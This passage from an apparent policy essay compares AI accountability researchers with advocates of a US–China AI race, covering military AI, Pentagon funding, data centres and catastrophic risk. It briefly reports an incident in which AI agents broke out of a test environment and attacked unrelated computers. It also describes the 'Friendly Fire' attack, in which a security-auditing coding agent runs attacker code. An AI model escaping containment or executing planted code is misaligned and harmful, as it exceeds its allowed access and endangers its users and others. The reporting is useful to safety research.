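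Finally, Suchman disputes the belief that autonomous weapons are inevitable and good for the United States. The commission expected AI to shorten military decisions from minutes to seconds, and concluded that weapons would need more autonomy. Suchman finds this circular, because automation causes the speed that then justifies more automation. States could agree to slow down instead, and by 2021 about 30 countries wanted to ban weapons that select and strike targets automatically. A commander could reply that slowing down is dangerous unless the enemy does the same. Suchman also distinguished between hitting a target precisely and choosing the right target. The strike on the school in Minab seems to have hit the wrong target precisely.

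She wanted Congress and the White House science office to debate the recommendations with a broader range of experts, and suggested more humanitarian aid and diplomacy as alternatives. There is little sign that she persuaded the people who set military budgets. The Pentagon's request for AI more than doubled over the next three years. The advice that the contest should never have started is also of little use to an official who has to protect the electricity grid this year.

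A conference in Washington in April 2026 raised the same difficulty. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) describes a panel that was asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for relations between the two countries over technology. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, accepted the word, whether or not it should be the right one. If both governments believe they are rivals, they will act on that belief, and a critic who rejects it still has to explain how either government could safely stop acting on it.

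### Accountability as a security measure

Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on safety standards already used in national security. They observe that there are accepted risk thresholds for nuclear and defence systems, but governments have agreed on none for AI. Military officials who expect reactors to be tested before use can find this argument persuasive without changing their views on China.

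Khlaaf's employer, the AI Now Institute, published a practical example in July 2026, when it demonstrated an attack it calls "Friendly Fire". When a user asks an AI coding agent to check open-source software for security holes, the agent can run an attacker's code on the user's machine. A tool that an agency buys for defence may therefore let an intruder in. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work. Even so, any security agency would want to learn about the flaw from a researcher before an enemy exploited it.

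Some evidence suggests that officials listen to arguments of this kind. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials at first mocked AI safety and wanted to focus on winning. They began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed the government on what Mythos could do, because the danger to the United States was already present. But the briefings came from a company and were about hacking, so they don't show that the same officials would respond to an accountability researcher with evidence of discrimination.

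This approach protects a right only while the right is useful to the state. If a face-recognition program often misidentifies dark-skinned women, a security agency has good reason to want the errors fixed, but fixing them also gives the agency a better tool for following everybody. Khlaaf herself has raised a similar problem, saying that the data used to train the most advanced models, which developers often scrape from the web or buy from brokers, can also help governments monitor people. Anyone who objects to that monitoring has to go beyond security arguments and argue that it is wrong even when it works.

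Officials can also acknowledge these harms and then prioritise something else. When a bipartisan House task force published a 253-page report on AI, Brennan, an associate director at AI Now, welcomed its description of bias, discrimination and lost jobs. But she found few meaningful recommendations for addressing them, and thought the report heavily favoured faster adoption, with national security and energy at its centre.

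### Workers, money and industrial policy

While the race narrative describes nations building AI, Suchman describes people on piecework services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorting images into categories so that a program can learn from them. Other people then have to judge whether the program's output makes sense. Whichever country leads in AI, a courier in Shanghai and a driver in Amsterdam have much the same complaint if an app assigns their work by undisclosed rules.

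Some of the criticism is about who pays for research. Suchman names Caltech and Carnegie Mellon among the commissioners' employers, and both universities receive extensive Pentagon funding. Researchers who depend on that money may be slow to ask whether a military system should exist at all, though Suchman doesn't show that the funding changed any particular finding. Khlaaf extends the point to industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). In AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she says the supposed arms race now drives policies that boost technology companies and help them avoid scrutiny of military products.

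The researchers make immediate demands, although their approach can seem to offer no rule that a government could adopt soon. The claim that too few companies hold too much power doesn't help an official who has to decide next month what an employer must tell job applicants. But in May 2025 Amba Kak, AI Now's co-executive director, testified against the proposed ten-year ban on state enforcement, according to the AI Now Institute. A year earlier, after the Senate had held nine "insight forums" on AI, Kak and Myers West called the forums a stalling tactic and said that a list of proposals was no substitute for "enforceable law".

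In December 2025 the AI Now Institute also brought together organisers who want to use policy to stop the expansion of data centres. Local authorities can act on this demand immediately by refusing planning permission. The demand conflicts with the race narrative more directly than most accountability rules do, because blocking a data centre reduces the computing power available to American companies. Its supporters therefore have to answer the claim that computing power decides the race, which requires returning to the arguments about finish lines and lasting leads.

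### Do these researchers play down China?

One objection is that accountability researchers spend so much time on American rhetoric that they neglect what the Chinese state does. Some recent reports on China give this objection some support, although they are not about accountability research. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), from an Australian think tank, covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages and the deployment of Chinese monitoring systems abroad. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems and calls those systems "a serious and growing threat" to American national security.

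Whittaker and colleagues can't fairly be accused of denying Chinese abuses, since they say that Chinese actors must answer for rights violations and that researchers should separate legitimate concerns from bluster. Their choice of examples is easier to criticise. Both of their Chinese examples show people resisting, and they call the discussion of facial recognition "thriving" without mentioning censorship. ASPI devotes a chapter to online censorship, including the use of algorithms to suppress dissent. Some of the discussion Whittaker and colleagues describe was no doubt real, but a reader who knew only their essay would overestimate how freely Chinese citizens can talk about the police.

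An American institute has good reason to concentrate on American companies, because its evidence can lead to a lawsuit or a new law at home. That justifies writing more about the United States, but not describing the other country inaccurately.

The charge of ignoring military competition applies more to Suchman than to Khlaaf and Myers West. Suchman bases her argument on the size of America's existing advantage and says little about what China's armed forces are building. Khlaaf and Myers West assume that the United States needs weapons and defences that work, so a stronger China would make their case for strict testing more urgent.

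### Arguing from motive

Accountability researchers often point out that the people who warn about China stand to gain from the warning. Suchman calls the commission's belief in an arms race self-interested, and Samm Sacks told the April conference that rivalry "serves specific actors and specific interests". Critics reply that the warnings may still be true.

The reception of Mythos supports the critics. Khlaaf called Anthropic's announcement "a marketing post" and said the company wanted to show that it was open for business. That may be true, but Firefox's developers still found the model very useful. Khlaaf also made better objections, which do not depend on Anthropic's motives. The company had not compared Mythos with existing automated tools or said how often it raised false alarms, and by limiting access it had prevented independent experts from checking its claims.

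People's employers are also a poor guide to their opinions. Selina Xu leads work on China and AI policy in the office of Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission. At the April conference, she doubted that the United States and China were pursuing the same goal and said it was unclear whether China was racing towards artificial general intelligence at all.

Arguments from motive can also become impossible to disprove, because companies seem to want profit when they oppose rules and favorable rules when they ask for them. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, described AI companies' recent conduct as "a ploy for regulatory capture" in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, and argued for holding them liable under existing laws. She may be right about the companies, but if both support for a rule and opposition to it count as evidence of bad faith,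 a legislator learns nothing about whether the rule is good.

A narrower version of the argument avoids this problem. Khlaaf says that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. That is a reason to have an outside examiner even if everyone at the company is honest, just as an honest business still needs an outside auditor for its accounts.

### Kak and Shanahan

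On 11 September 2026, two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit, Kak and Shanahan appeared on the same panel at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. Hendrix asked the panellists to set China aside for a moment and say what they would tell the lawmakers down the street (*AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations answered first. She said that America would lead best by relying on its strengths, including openness, due process and accountability. Her example was a data centre in Memphis that had terrible effects on people living nearby. She said the permit rules that should have protected them already existed, but officials had cut the process short in their rush to support AI. In a complaint similar to the funding critique, she said that neither Americans nor many of the people building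 the technology know who finances AI companies.

Kak and Shanahan came to the question from very different careers. Kak has spent years arguing for legal limits on technology companies. Shanahan founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, and Suchman had named him in 2021 as part of the coalition promoting military AI.

Their other work has more in common than this suggests. CMIST's *National Security AI in Practice* (2026), the notice for Shanahan's talk at Carnegie Mellon University that October, lists his priorities as testing military AI in realistic conditions, adapting governance to new capabilities, and improving how people and machines work together. It also describes AI's effects as depending as much on people, culture and institutional incentives as on chips and models, and accountability researchers have been saying something similar for years. Kak's colleague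 Khlaaf thinks military AI is much less reliable than its marketing suggests, especially in combat, so she and Shanahan both have reason to want tests that resemble a real war.

Shanahan and Kak differ mainly over who sees the results and what happens next. The Pentagon could pursue all of Shanahan's priorities without telling outsiders, and those priorities assume that the armed forces will keep using AI. Kak wants laws that someone outside the Pentagon can enforce, and she has defended states' right to pass them. Better testing of Maven before the Minab strike would not have given the children's families or Congress any right to an explanation.

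### Catastrophic risk

Critics who fear that people could lose control of AI think accountability researchers say too little about that risk. Suchman told Hendrix in 2021 that many people in the field doubted AI would ever exceed human abilities, and that most recognised its limits. Khlaaf was similarly sceptical in 2026 about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which began when AI agents broke out of a test environment. She called the headlines about machines going rogue the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem. In her view, OpenAI had set "a task with poor parameters". It had also let the models connect to a service for downloading software, so the test environment was never properly sealed.

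This is a useful engineering diagnosis that points to things a company could fix. But it explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they attacked computers unrelated to their task. A company should investigate that behavior as well as fix the weaknesses that allowed it. If stronger agents are more likely to look for such weaknesses, better-sealed tests will be necessary but may not be enough.

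The two groups still often want the same things from a legislature. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to back an international framework that could slow AI development. No laboratory felt able to slow down alone. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and war, said that nobody could trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should believe its leaders when they call the technology dangerous. She wanted companies to answer for the harm they had already done and rules to prevent future harm. Independent audits, incident reports and real penalties would help with both.

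The groups have dealt with security officials differently. In September 2020, half a year before Suchman rejected the commission's premises, GCRI, FLI and CHAI, three organisations concerned with catastrophic and long-term risks, offered it advice. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), they thanked the commission for the chance to inform its final report. Jason Matheny, who came from the same field, worked for the commission itself. People who expect a catastrophe may support a national lead if they think it will allow more time for safety, whereas AI Now's researchers tend to see the pursuit of that lead as part of the problem.

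They can also disagree about secrecy. Khlaaf criticised the limits on access to Mythos, but someone worried about attacks on hospitals would probably call them responsible. Giving vetted outside examiners full access would address much of both concerns, but the public would still have to trust what the examiners reported.

They disagree about diplomacy in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a broad détente over AI "neither realistic nor desirable" and recommends talks confined to the most extreme risks. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. Talks this narrow may succeed partly because they leave out surveillance and censorship, the abuses for which Whittaker and colleagues want to hold Chinese actors accountable. An agreement on extreme risks would not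 help a minority under surveillance in China, but Congress could still require tests of the software that American landlords and employers use.
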